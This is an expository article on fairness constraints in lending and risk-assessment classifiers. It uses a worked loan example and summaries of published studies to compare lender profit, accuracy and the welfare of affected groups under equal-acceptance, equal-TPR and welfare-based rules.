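The equal-TPR rule costs the lender 50. The lender gives up 20 by refusing the people in group 1 who score 0.6, and loses 30 by accepting the people in group 2 who score 0.4. Under the equal-acceptance rule, the lender makes both changes and also refuses 200 people in group 1 who score 0.8, which costs another 120.

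The equal-acceptance rule reduces profit by 35% but lowers accuracy only from 79.5% to 71%. Most studies of fairness constraints report accuracy, so a lender that reads a drop of "a few points" as a small cost could lose much more profit than it expects.

Under both constraints, the lender still accepts the highest-scoring applicants in each group first. But Baumann and colleagues show that under equal precision, which requires the same share of borrowers to repay in each group, the most profitable rule sometimes accepts the lowest-scoring people in one group and refuses the highest-scoring.

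### Closing part of a gap

A lender can also use a smaller λ to close only part of the gap. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further reduction of the same size costs at least as much as the last, because the lender makes the least costly changes first.

In the loan example, the lender loses the least utility by closing the acceptance-rate gap with changes to decisions near the threshold. Refusing the 100 people in group 1 who score 0.6 and accepting the 150 in group 2 who score 0.4 loses 0.2 per person, or 50 in total. These changes reduce the gap from 0.45 to 0.20 and bring the lender to the equal-TPR rule. To remove the remaining 0.20, the lender has to refuse people who score 0.8, which loses 0.6 per person, or 120 in total. The changes near the threshold therefore remove more than half of the gap but account for less than a third of the total loss.

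The TPR gap closes more evenly. Accepting the people in group 2 who score 0.4 narrows it from 0.30 to 0.10 at a cost of 30, and refusing the people in group 1 who score 0.6 closes the rest at a cost of 20. The lender would start with group 2, because each qualified borrower there changes the group's TPR twice as much as one in group 1.

λ has a practical meaning here, as the cost of the next small reduction. At the equal-acceptance rule, where λ is 600, reducing the acceptance-rate gap by one percentage point costs the lender 6. Near the single-threshold rule, it costs 2.

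Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) set group-specific thresholds for Adult Income, a widely used dataset of American census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. They varied the allowed acceptance-rate gap and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

| Gap allowed | Gap measured | Accuracy |
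|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 80.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 80.5% |
| 0.06 | 0.054 | 80.0% |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 79.4% |
| 0 | 0.008 | 79.1% |

Reducing the gap from 0.14 to 0.10 lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, and reducing it from 0.04 to 0 lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. The measured gap does not quite reach zero in the last row because the thresholds come from a limited sample. Zeng and colleagues also prove that estimating the thresholds adds to the loss that would remain with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on the data, since errors in the scores themselves are sometimes larger.

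### Credit scores from 2003

The best-known estimate of what these rules cost a lender is from the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, who used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for people recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. A defaulter was anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

Hardt and colleagues did not have a lender's accounts, so they inferred its costs from lenders' behaviour. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. If a lender breaks even at that score, a loan to a defaulter must cost it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a good borrower. The researchers then found the most profitable thresholds under several constraints.

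| Constraint | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| A separate profit-maximizing threshold for each race | 100% |
| The same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true-positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

With the real scores, a common threshold earns slightly less than the maximum because the scores were not equally calibrated, so the 82% point fell at a different score for each race. In the loan example, where the scores are calibrated, a common threshold earns the maximum. The equal-TPR and equal-acceptance rules in that example earn 90% and 65% of the maximum. These figures are close to those for the real scores, but partly by coincidence, since the two lenders break even at different points.

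Closing the TPR gap cost less than a quarter as much as closing the acceptance-rate gap. Among people who would not default, the common threshold made it much harder for Black people to get a loan than for others, while equal acceptance rates made it easier.

Equalized odds is expensive for a different reason. It also requires equal false-positive rates, which the lender can achieve only by making its decisions for every group as inaccurate as those for the group that is hardest to predict. In the loan example, the equal-TPR rule accepts 30% of the unqualified people in group 1 but only 23% of those in group 2. To satisfy equalized odds at the lowest cost, the lender has to make 50 more bad loans in group 2 and no more good ones. It could do this by accepting eight-ninths of the people in group 2 who score 0.4 and one-ninth of those who score 0.1. Its profit would fall to 390, with no clear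 benefit to anyone.

Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only after a lender has run out of ways to improve its data. Suppose the lender in the example learned to tell which of the 150 people in group 2 with a score of 0.4 would repay. It would then earn 550 without a constraint and 530 with equal true-positive rates, so closing the gap would cost 20 instead of 50.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. The scores are more than twenty years old, and the calculation counts everyone with a score as an applicant and a missed payment on any account as a loss to the lender. The actual default rate on new loans at a score of 620 was only about 2%. The ranking of the constraints is more informative than the percentages, which also depend on the assumed break-even point.

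### Changing the thresholds, the training or the data

All the rules so far adjust the thresholds of a finished model (post-processing). A developer can instead apply the constraint during training (in-processing) or alter the data before training (pre-processing). Zeng and colleagues show that, with enough data and knowledge of each applicant's group, all three can lead to the same best rule. The equal-TPR rule, with thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, illustrates how.

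To change the training, the developer weights mistakes differently in the two groups. Accepting an unqualified person counts as twice as bad as refusing a qualified one in group 1, and half as bad in group 2. A model that minimizes the total weighted error will accept only people whose chance of repaying is above 2/3 in group 1 and above 1/3 in group 2.

To change the data, the developer deletes a random half of the qualified people in group 1 and a random half of the unqualified people in group 2. This leaves 30 qualified and 40 unqualified people among those in group 1 who scored 0.6, so a newly trained model gives them a score of 0.43. It leaves 60 qualified and 45 unqualified people among those in group 2 who scored 0.4, so their new score is 0.57. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the new model makes exactly the same decisions as the equal-TPR rule.

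Deleting records means the dataset no longer represents the applicants, and the new scores no longer match repayment rates. A lender that also uses its scores to set interest rates or reserves would have to keep the original scores.

Adjusting thresholds is the simplest of the three methods, and it works even if the lender bought the model from someone else. Hardt and colleagues point out that it needs only summary statistics for each group, which helps protect privacy. Altering the training data to remove the link between group and outcome also works with standard software, but it does not guarantee equal decisions, because real applicants' files still differ between groups. Constraining the training gives a developer the most control over what the model learns, but it is the hardest to do well, and some versions are unstable.

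*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* is a recent example of constrained training. Tabular foundation models are trained once, on a huge variety of tables, and then make predictions for a new table from a few labelled examples, without further training. A bank that uses one therefore has no training stage at which to add its own constraint. The paper adds a second predictor, which predicts each person's group from the model's internal representation of their file, and trains the representation to make that prediction fail. The user marks one column, such as gender, as sensitive. Across 132 test tasks, this improved the fairness measures by 32–75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of the same kind, and reduced accuracy by 2–11%.

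### When the lender may not use group membership

That model does not use the group of the person it is assessing. Many developers want this because of the legal limits on group-specific thresholds. A common compromise is to use group membership during training but not when the model makes decisions.

Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rule in this case. The lender still faces a charge for widening the gap, but it has to estimate the charge from the applicant's file. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances that someone with this file belongs to group 1 or group 2, the threshold for equal acceptance rates becomes

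1/2 + (λ/2) × (r₁/n₁ − r₂/n₂)

The more an applicant's file resembles those of group 1, the higher the threshold she faces. A member of group 2 whose job or address is typical of group 1 therefore faces a higher threshold, even though the constraint is meant to help her group, while a member of group 1 with an atypical file faces a lower one. If the files reveal everyone's group, the rule reduces to a separate threshold for each group.

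If the files contain little information about group beyond the score, equalizing acceptance rates can force a lender to refuse higher-scoring applicants and accept lower-scoring ones. In the loan example, 80% of the people who score 0.8 are in group 1, so accepting them widens the acceptance-rate gap. The people who score 0.6 are evenly split between the groups. If the lender sees only scores and has to equalize acceptance rates, its best option is to accept the 200 people who score 0.6 and refuse all 750 who score 0.8. It earns 40, compared with 320 when it can use group membership.

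Requiring equal true-positive rates produces a similar distortion. Under this constraint, the lender earns the most by accepting everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.4 and a random 58% of those who score 0.8. Both true-positive rates are then 0.63, and the lender earns about 253 instead of 440. In both groups, the most reliable applicants have a worse chance of getting a loan than people who will probably default.

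Real files contain much more than four scores, so a real model would seldom do anything this blatant. But the same pressure exists, and comparing the two groups' averages would not reveal it. An auditor should also check whether, within each group, people with better prospects are still more likely to be accepted.

### A limit on scores may not limit decisions

Constrained training also has difficulty reducing the acceptance-rate gap directly. Training usually makes many tiny adjustments to a model, each in the direction that improves the result. A tiny adjustment changes everyone's score slightly but usually changes no decisions, so the gap stays the same whichever direction the adjustment takes. Developers therefore often constrain the gap between the groups' average scores instead.

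Two groups can have the same average score but different acceptance rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.45, while half of group B scores 0.55 and half scores 0.35. Both averages are 0.45, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 accepts no one in group A and half of group B.

Rivas and Frank constrained scores in this way in their experiments on 45,222 records from Adult Income, comparing men with women. Sex was not an input to the models. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on three random splits of the data. They were mainly interested in models that withstand manipulation, so the training data included deliberately altered values for features such as age and working hours. The figures below are for unaltered test data, in percentage points, with and without a limit of about 12 points on the gap in average scores.

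| | Logistic regression: no limit | Logistic regression: limit | Neural network: no limit | Neural network: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-rate gap (men minus women) | 18.5 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| TPR gap (men minus women) | 17.3 | −3.0 | 8.7 | −8.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 74.0 | 69.1 | 77.5 | 74.3 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of qualified and unqualified people whom the model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50.)

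Roughly halving the acceptance-rate gap reversed the average TPR gap. In the neural network, the reversed gap is as large as the original. Someone who monitored only acceptance rates would have seen their gap shrink and missed the reversal in TPR.

Most of the change came from accepting fewer men. With the logistic regression, men's acceptance rate fell by 8.4 points and women's rose by 1.0. Among people with high incomes, men's TPR fell by 15.8 points and women's rose by 4.5.

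Three repetitions are too few to say exactly where the reversal happens. The logistic regression's figure of −3.0 has a standard deviation of 4.4 across the repetitions, so the true value could easily be zero. Rivas and Frank also tried stricter and looser limits and several strengths of manipulation. The TPR gap changed sign in 18 of 24 individual series, so tightening the limit often reverses the gap, but not always.

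Limiting the gap in average scores only loosely controls the gap in acceptance rates. In tests on heavily manipulated data, the strictest limit allowed a gap of about 7 points in average scores, but the acceptance-rate gap ended at 0.3 points for the logistic regression and 2.9 for the neural network. The logistic regression's balanced accuracy fell to 59%. On other data, the acceptance-rate gap could be larger than the limit on the score gap, and developers can only find out by measuring decisions on data they did not use for training.

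### Costs measured against unreliable records

These costs are all calculated by treating the recorded outcomes as correct. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that this overstates the cost of fairness when the records are biased.

They used the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. From a range of models, they compared the most accurate one with one that labels Black people and others low-risk at nearly the same rate. When accuracy was measured against the risk of rearrest recorded in the data, closing this gap reduced it by 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. They then checked the predictions against follow-up records of who was rearrested within two years.

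| | Most accurate model | Model with almost no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly labelled high-risk | 63 | 2 |
| Others wrongly labelled high-risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black people wrongly labelled low-risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly labelled low-risk | 124 | 171 |

Almost nobody is now wrongly labelled high-risk, but total mistakes rise from 321 to 424. Models trained to satisfy equalized odds gave similar results. These figures appear to support the claim that increasing fairness reduces public safety.

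Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is a poor and racially biased measure of the risk of violent crime. The data include arrests for much less serious offences. According to survey figures they cite, Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. Some of the people counted as "mistakes" in the lower half of the table may therefore have been rearrested without ever being dangerous.

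The argument is sound but limited. In the table, the model with almost no gap wrongly labels 190 more people low-risk. If 52 of them posed no danger that would justify detention, and every other record was right, the two models would make about the same number of mistakes. That number is not implausible, but nobody knows the true one, and the other records surely contain errors too, since many crimes never lead to an arrest. The study gives reason to doubt the measured increase in mistakes, but it doesn't show that the real increase is small.

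In this search, models with smaller gaps tended to be less accurate. That gives little support to the cited research, which suggests that developers can almost always find another model that is just as accurate and treats the groups less unequally, though this may be true of many systems.

Their claim that ordinary models amplify bias needs a similar qualification. The ratio of favourable outcomes for Black people to those for others was 0.48 in the original data and 0.38 in the predictions of a standard model. In the loan example, the ratio drops by a comparable amount, from 0.50 between the base rates to 0.36 between the acceptance rates under the single-threshold rule. The loan records are accurate and the scores are calibrated, so the drop comes entirely from turning scores into yes-or-no decisions. Amplification of this size affects the people concerned, but it is not evidence that the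 records are biased.

The article also describes an earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou of 2019 American mortgage applications. Constrained training reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for everyone else. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

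Here "accuracy" means agreement with lenders' decisions at the time. If a lender turned down a Black applicant, a model that approves her is counted as wrong whether or not she would have repaid. The 7,772 additional approvals could have been mostly good loans or mostly bad ones, and a lender would need repayment data to find out which.

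## Checking whether each group is better off

A lender can close either gap at a known cost to itself, and the people in group 2 may still gain nothing. To find out whether they benefit, an analyst has to put a value on what happens to the applicants.

Suppose a loan is worth +1 to someone who repays it and −2 to someone who defaults, because a default can bring debt collectors and years of bad credit. A refusal is worth 0. The table shows the resulting group utilities. Its last two columns instead assume that every loan is worth +1 whether or not the borrower repays, so group utility equals the acceptance rate.

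| Rule | Group 1 (default −2) | Group 2 (default −2) | Group 1 (default +1) | Group 2 (default +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-threshold | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Equal-TPR | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Equal-acceptance | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a default is worth −2, both constraints harm group 2. Under either one, the lender approves the 150 people in the group who score 0.4. Sixty of them repay and gain 60 in total, but 90 default and lose 180. Group 2's average utility drops below zero, so its members would do better on average if the lender refused them all. If every loan is instead worth +1, the same 150 loans raise the group's average utility from 0.25 to 0.40.

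If a default has a utility of −2, closing the TPR gap even helps group 1, because the lender stops lending to people who score 0.6, who would lose 0.2 each on average. The difference in utility between the groups grows from 0.18 to 0.32. The equal-acceptance rule leaves both groups worse off than the single-threshold rule. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) show more generally that tightening a parity constraint can lower the welfare of both groups.

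The single-threshold rule isn't ideal for applicants either. With these weights, a loan to someone with score s is worth 3s − 2 to them on average, which is positive only when s is above two-thirds. A common threshold of 0.7 would give the groups utilities of 0.24 and 0.06, the highest that either can reach. Its TPR gap would be 0.40, which is larger than under the rule it replaces, even though it is the best rule for both groups.

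### Finding and testing the weights

A lender's accounts show its own gains and losses, but there is no similar record of how a default affects borrowers. One option is to follow borrowers for a few years and compare their income, savings and housing with those of similar people whom the lender refused. Accepting applicants at random, if the lender can afford it, makes this comparison much more reliable. Surveys can cover things that financial records miss, such as stress, although people who have never defaulted may misjudge how bad default is.

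The weights don't have to be exact. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 and a default loses L. Group 2's utility is then 0.18 − 0.07L under the single-threshold rule and 0.24 − 0.16L under either constraint.

| Loss from a default (L) | Single-threshold | Either constraint | Effect of the constraint on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 | better off |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.16 | better off |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | worse off, though still better off than with no loans |
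| 2 | 0.04 | −0.08 | worse off than with no loans |

The effect on group 2 changes sign at L = 2/3. If plausible estimates of L run from 1 to 3, the constraints harm group 2 whatever the exact figure. If they run from 0.4 to 1, the analyst doesn't know whether the constraints help and should report that.

She should also vary the value of a refusal, because a refused applicant may turn to a much more expensive lender. If every refusal lowers the applicant's utility by c and a default still lowers it by 2, the extra loans help group 2 only when c is above 0.8. If a refusal hurts only the people who would have repaid, c must be above 2.

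### Levelling down

Suppose the lender has already adopted the equal-TPR rule, and a regulator tells it to close the remaining acceptance-rate gap of 0.20. Under the equal-acceptance rule, group 2 still gets the same 400 loans. The only change is that the lender refuses 200 more people in group 1, 160 of whom would have repaid.

Group 1's utility falls from 0.24 to 0.16, and the lender's profit also falls. This result holds for a wide range of weights, since group 1 is worse off whenever a default costs less than four times what a repaid loan is worth. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) compares such outcomes to an overloaded boat on which nobody is thrown overboard and everyone drowns. It argues that strict equality, which the field adopted more or less by default, causes avoidable harm of this kind.

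Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Going back to the equal-TPR rule would be such a change, but it would also bring back the acceptance-rate gap. Hu and Chen therefore conclude that always preferring the "more fair" classifier violates the principle.

Hertweck and colleagues (2024) mention an egalitarian reply from the philosophers Cohen and Temkin, who hold that justice means equality in conditions people did not choose, even when levelling down is the only way to reach it. But justice is then one value among several, so an egalitarian can call the equal-acceptance rule more just and still prefer the equal-TPR rule overall, because under equal acceptance 160 people lose good loans and nobody benefits. I think this position is consistent, but it gives little support to a strict constraint, which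 leaves no room for weighing one value against another.

Another reply is that a group gap was never meant to measure welfare. Hertweck and colleagues argue that it is only a sign of structural injustice. If so, the lender should look for the cause of the gap, because refusing 200 good applicants would close the gap but leave that cause in place.

The utilities may also omit the effects that a decision about one person has on others. Blandin and Kash point out that most fairness definitions assume there are no such effects. If both groups are bidding for the same houses, fewer loans to group 1 could lower prices and help group 2 after all. This is plausible for mortgages but much less so for car loans.

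Equalizing the groups' utilities directly does not prevent levelling down. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) considers such a constraint for firms that maximize profit. In the loan example, with a default valued at −2, the cheapest way for the lender to comply is to leave group 2's utility at 0.04 and make bad loans to group 1. It would lend to the 100 people in group 1 who score 0.4 and to about 59 of those who score 0.1, lowering group 1's utility from 0.22 to 0.04. The lender would lose 67 of its 490 in profit, and nothing would change for anyone in group 2.

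Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equality only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. (They wrote "better off", but only "worse off" rules out levelling down.) In the loan example, this safeguard would leave the gap open, because group 2 cannot get above 0.06 and group 1 starts at 0.22.

### Delayed impact on credit scores

The best-known study of whether fairness constraints help their intended beneficiaries is by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They measure benefit by the change in a group's average credit score after one round of lending. A borrower's score rises by c₊ if she repays and falls by c₋ if she defaults, and a refusal leaves it alone. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, the expected change from a loan is

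Δ(x) = c₊·ρ(x) − c₋·(1 − ρ(x))

The change in the group's average score is a sum over all scores x. Each term is the share of the group with score x, times the share of those people whom the lender accepts, times Δ(x). Liu and colleagues call a positive total improvement, a total of zero stagnation, and a negative total decline or active harm. They call it relative harm when a group does worse than it would under the most profitable rule.

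Their simulation uses c₊ = 75 points and c₋ = 150, the same ratio as the weights of +1 and −2, so multiplying group 2's utilities by 75 converts them to points. The lender accepts the highest-scoring people first.

| Share of group 2 accepted | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 15% | +4.5 |
| 25% (single-threshold rule) | +3 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 40% (either constraint) | −6 |
| 100% | −82.5 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while the lender accepts people who will probably repay, reaches a peak, and then falls below zero. A fairness constraint's effect on a group depends on where it moves the group along the curve. Liu and colleagues prove that equal acceptance rates and equal true-positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline.

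The most profitable rule cannot cause decline if the loss from a default, relative to the gain from repayment, is larger for the lender than for the borrower. Such a lender stops before the loans become harmful. They think this is the usual case, because a bank risks the whole loan to earn the interest. The lender in the loan example is less cautious, so its single threshold is already past the peak.

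Equal acceptance rates cause decline when the disadvantaged group is small and lending to it at the rate that suits the other group would lower its average score. A lender loses little money on a small group, so it equalizes the rates mostly by changing that group's rate. When group 2 had only 100 applicants in the earlier calculation, the equal-acceptance rule gave loans to 70 of them and 43 defaulted, which gave the group a utility of −0.59, or an average fall of 44 points.

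Equal true-positive rates can cause the same kind of harm, but they are often more conservative. Liu and colleagues show that if the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted downwards, in some cases equal acceptance rates cause decline while equal true-positive rates cause improvement.

Equalizing true-positive rates can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender accepts 10% of group A, including 90% of its qualified members, and 45% of group B, including 80% of its qualified members. Group A has the lower acceptance rate but the higher true-positive rate, so closing the gap in true-positive rates can mean fewer loans for group A. Equalizing acceptance rates never reduces lending to a group that starts with the lower acceptance rate.

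Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had analysed, with a population of 18% Black and 82% White borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal acceptance rates lowered the Black group's average score. Equal true-positive rates changed that score by about as much as maximising profit with no fairness constraint did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither constraint lowered the group's average score.

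The difference comes from the banks' break-even points. Borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%, but the first bank breaks even at 80% and the second at 91%. The second bank therefore turns away many more people whom a loan would help, so a constraint can increase its lending by more before it does harm.

Errors in the scores can also make a constraint more useful. If a lender underestimates how many people in a group will repay, it lends too little to them, and extra loans are more likely to help. In the loan example, if 110 of the 150 people in group 2 who score 0.4 would actually repay, lending to them would raise the group's total utility by 30 instead of lowering it by 120. Someone who distrusts the records therefore has a reason to expect both constraints to help more.

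Liu and colleagues propose an alternative in which the lender maximizes the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up, without comparing the groups. A cautious bank would make more loans to that group under this rule, but the lender in the loan example would make fewer, since group 2 does best when the lender accepts only the 150 people who score 0.8. The lender loses 20, group 2's utility rises from 0.04 to 0.06, and the acceptance-rate gap widens to 0.55. Few regulators would welcome a gap that large, and they would be right to ask how certain the −2 used to calculate group 2's utility is.

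### Feedback over several rounds

The 2018 model stops after one round, but people reapply with their new scores. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether a lender that gives more weight to fairness can itself end up better off when people reapply.

A lender breaks even on average when it lends to an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying. If the lender refuses her, her score stays the same, and a loan to her next time would still only break even. If it accepts her and she repays, her score rises and her next loan is profitable. If she defaults, her score falls and the lender can refuse her next time. Lending to people near the threshold can therefore increase the lender's later profits.

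Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight can always give it more and improve its own results, the fairness measure or both, without making either worse. This holds most easily when fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group. When fairness means equality, the lender may also refuse more people in the other group, and the gains have to outweigh what it loses in that group.

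The applicant in this example doesn't share in the gain, as Valdrighi and colleagues make clear. If repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying can expect to lose 37.5 points. If the lender's loss counts wrong decisions, the lender can even benefit from defaults, because someone whose score has collapsed is easier to refuse correctly. A result can therefore be good for the lender and narrow the measured gap while leaving people in the group worse off.

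*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) follows lending over a much longer period, using 12,000 simulated men and 12,000 simulated women with characteristics taken from census data. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthier and has had more loans approved. The lending algorithm learns by trial and error, and the researchers varied its objective.

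| Aim | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the TPR gap | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 |

The penalty on the TPR gap hardly affected the wealth gap, and the difference between 1,181 and 1,087 is well within the variation between runs. The algorithm equalized approvals early, then the penalty faded and it optimized only for profit. Men started out wealthier, applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women getting a loan in each period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. The TPR gap only covers people who apply, so it doesn't capture any of this.

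Another algorithm, which did not account for how its decisions affected later applications, ended up approving nearly everyone. Men and women were then equally likely to have their loan applications approved, but the wealth gap between them was over 3,100.

The simulation makes lending look safer than it is, because a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. The harm that Liu and colleagues describe cannot occur in it, so lending to almost everyone unsurprisingly benefits applicants. A small wealth gap also would not prove that women had gained. Palit and colleagues present the simulator as a test-bed, not a recipe for fair lending.

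Other recent work also studies fairness beyond single decisions. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proposes limiting the difference between the groups' average scores, immediately and over time. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds that fairness in immediate benefits need not conflict with long-term fairness. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a lender whose two groups diverge until it violates demographic parity, and tracks the average and largest increase in unfairness since the start. An auditor could track group utilities in the same way.

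### Alternatives to equality

Baumann and colleagues describe three other standards for comparing group utilities:

- **Maximin** picks the rule under which the worse-off group has the highest utility.
- **Priority** picks the rule with the highest value of k × (utility of the worse-off group) + (utility of the better-off group), where k is greater than 1.
- **Sufficiency** accepts any rule under which every group reaches a minimum utility t.

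When a default is worth −2 to the borrower and the number of loans is unlimited, maximin and priority both choose the common threshold of 0.7, which is best for each group separately. They make different choices when the groups compete for loans. Suppose the lender has money for only 700 loans, a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, and a default is worth 0.

| Aim | Loans to groups 1 and 2 | Utilities | Acceptance-rate gap | TPR gap |
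|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, with ties going to group 2 | 550, 150 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| At least 0.15 each, then highest total | 500, 200 | 0.40, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Priority with k = 1.5 | 450, 250 | 0.36, 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Maximin | 300, 400 | 0.24, 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

Maximin helps group 2 most but results in 80 fewer successful loans than the highest total. Priority moves fewer loans to group 2, because moving a loan from a group 1 applicant who scores 0.8 to a group 2 applicant who scores 0.4 is worthwhile only if k is above 2. Priority also happens to close the TPR gap for any k between 1.33 and 2.

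Baumann and colleagues use the example of a new cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but causes serious side effects in some patients for a year. They measure utility in disability-adjusted life years, a standard unit in health economics in which −1 is the loss of a year of full health. A patient who takes the drug without side effects gets 0, an untreated patient gets −0.4, and a patient with side effects gets −0.8. Treatment is better than no treatment only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%.

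The hospital also uses a 50% threshold, because of cost. It treats fewer minority patients because they are more likely to have side effects, as the clinical trials represented them poorly. People prone to side effects deserve a cure as much as anyone else, but to equalize treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, and it might also turn away majority patients whom the drug would probably help.

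If the scores from the loan example are used as the chances of avoiding side effects, moving from the single-threshold rule to the equal-acceptance rule lowers utility from −0.248 to −0.304 in group 1 and from −0.356 to −0.368 in group 2. Under maximin, the hospital would keep its threshold. If the side effects were milder, at −0.5, the equal-acceptance rule would instead raise group 2's utility, from −0.335 to −0.320.

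### When maximizing welfare gives equal rates

In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) ask when the policy that maximizes welfare also gives groups equal rates. They measure welfare with alpha fairness, the sum of u^(1−α)/(1 − α) over everyone, where u is a person's utility. If α is 0, this is total utility. As α rises, gains to people with low utility count for more, and at very high values only the worst-off matter. At α = 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of utility, an established compromise that goes back to the mathematician John Nash.

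The decision-maker maximizes this sum with a fixed number of places by selecting the people whose selection increases it most. At α = 1, raising someone from 1 to 1.6 adds 0.47, while raising someone from 2 to 3 adds 0.41. A person who starts with less can therefore be selected first even if she gains less.

Chen and colleagues apply this to invented populations in which the protected group starts with less. In one of them, protected people benefit somewhat less from selection and there are places for 60% of the population. Equal acceptance rates are optimal there at α = 0.83. At α = 1, the protected group should have the higher acceptance rate, so by this standard demographic parity would select too few protected people.

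The result reverses if selection can do harm. In another population, a third of the protected group would be worse off if selected, for example because they would default on a mortgage and be evicted. The protected group's best acceptance rate then never rises above two-thirds, whatever α is, and if there are places for 80% of the population, no value of α justifies equal acceptance rates. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximizing alpha fairness never means selecting people who would be harmed. This holds only if enough people benefit to fill the places, since their model requires the decision-maker to fill them all.

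When there are fewer places than qualified people, equal true-positive rates are generally optimal at a lower α than equal acceptance rates, which makes them the less demanding standard. When there are as many places as qualified people, the true-positive rates match only if the decision-maker selects exactly the qualified people. Chen and colleagues conclude that the TPR gap reflects only accuracy in such cases, but they assume that every qualified person in a group ranks above every unqualified one. Real scores don't rank people that accurately. In the loan example, the equal-TPR rule has a true-positive rate of 0.80 in both groups but still makes many mistakes.

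### What the alternatives require

To compute group utility, an auditor needs a value for each combination of decision and outcome, which the acceptance-rate and TPR gaps don't require. But utility can be easier to measure than the TPR when a refusal is worth 0 to everyone, because only borrowers then affect the total and the lender already knows which of them repaid. From the lender's records, the auditor can calculate that group 2's utility is 0.04, but can only place the group's TPR between 0.19 and 1.

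The missing outcomes matter again when she compares rules. Hertweck and colleagues note that equality and sufficiency can be checked against the actual distribution, while maximin and priority require a comparison with what else was feasible. To tell whether 0.04 is the best group 2 could get, she would have to estimate the group's utility under other rules, some of which would accept people the lender now refuses.

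Someone also has to decide which rules count as feasible. If the lender is allowed to insist on a profit of at least 480, the highest utility it can offer group 2 falls from 0.06 to 0.05. The minimum t, the extra weight k and the value of α are also moral choices that can't be found in a dataset.

Alpha fairness also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 10 to everyone's utility leaves every gap between groups unchanged, but in the example with logarithms it reverses the order, putting the person who starts with more first. Chen and colleagues need positive utilities and allow adding a constant to get them, so an analyst should check that her conclusion holds with a different constant.

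Finally, "worst-off" can refer to a group or to individuals. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six workers from two groups who earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. The groups alternate along the scale in one version, while the marginalized group has the three lowest wages in the other. Maximin applied to individuals rates the two versions equally, because someone earns €10 in both. To detect the difference, Hertweck and colleagues suggest comparing the worst-off 5% of each group.
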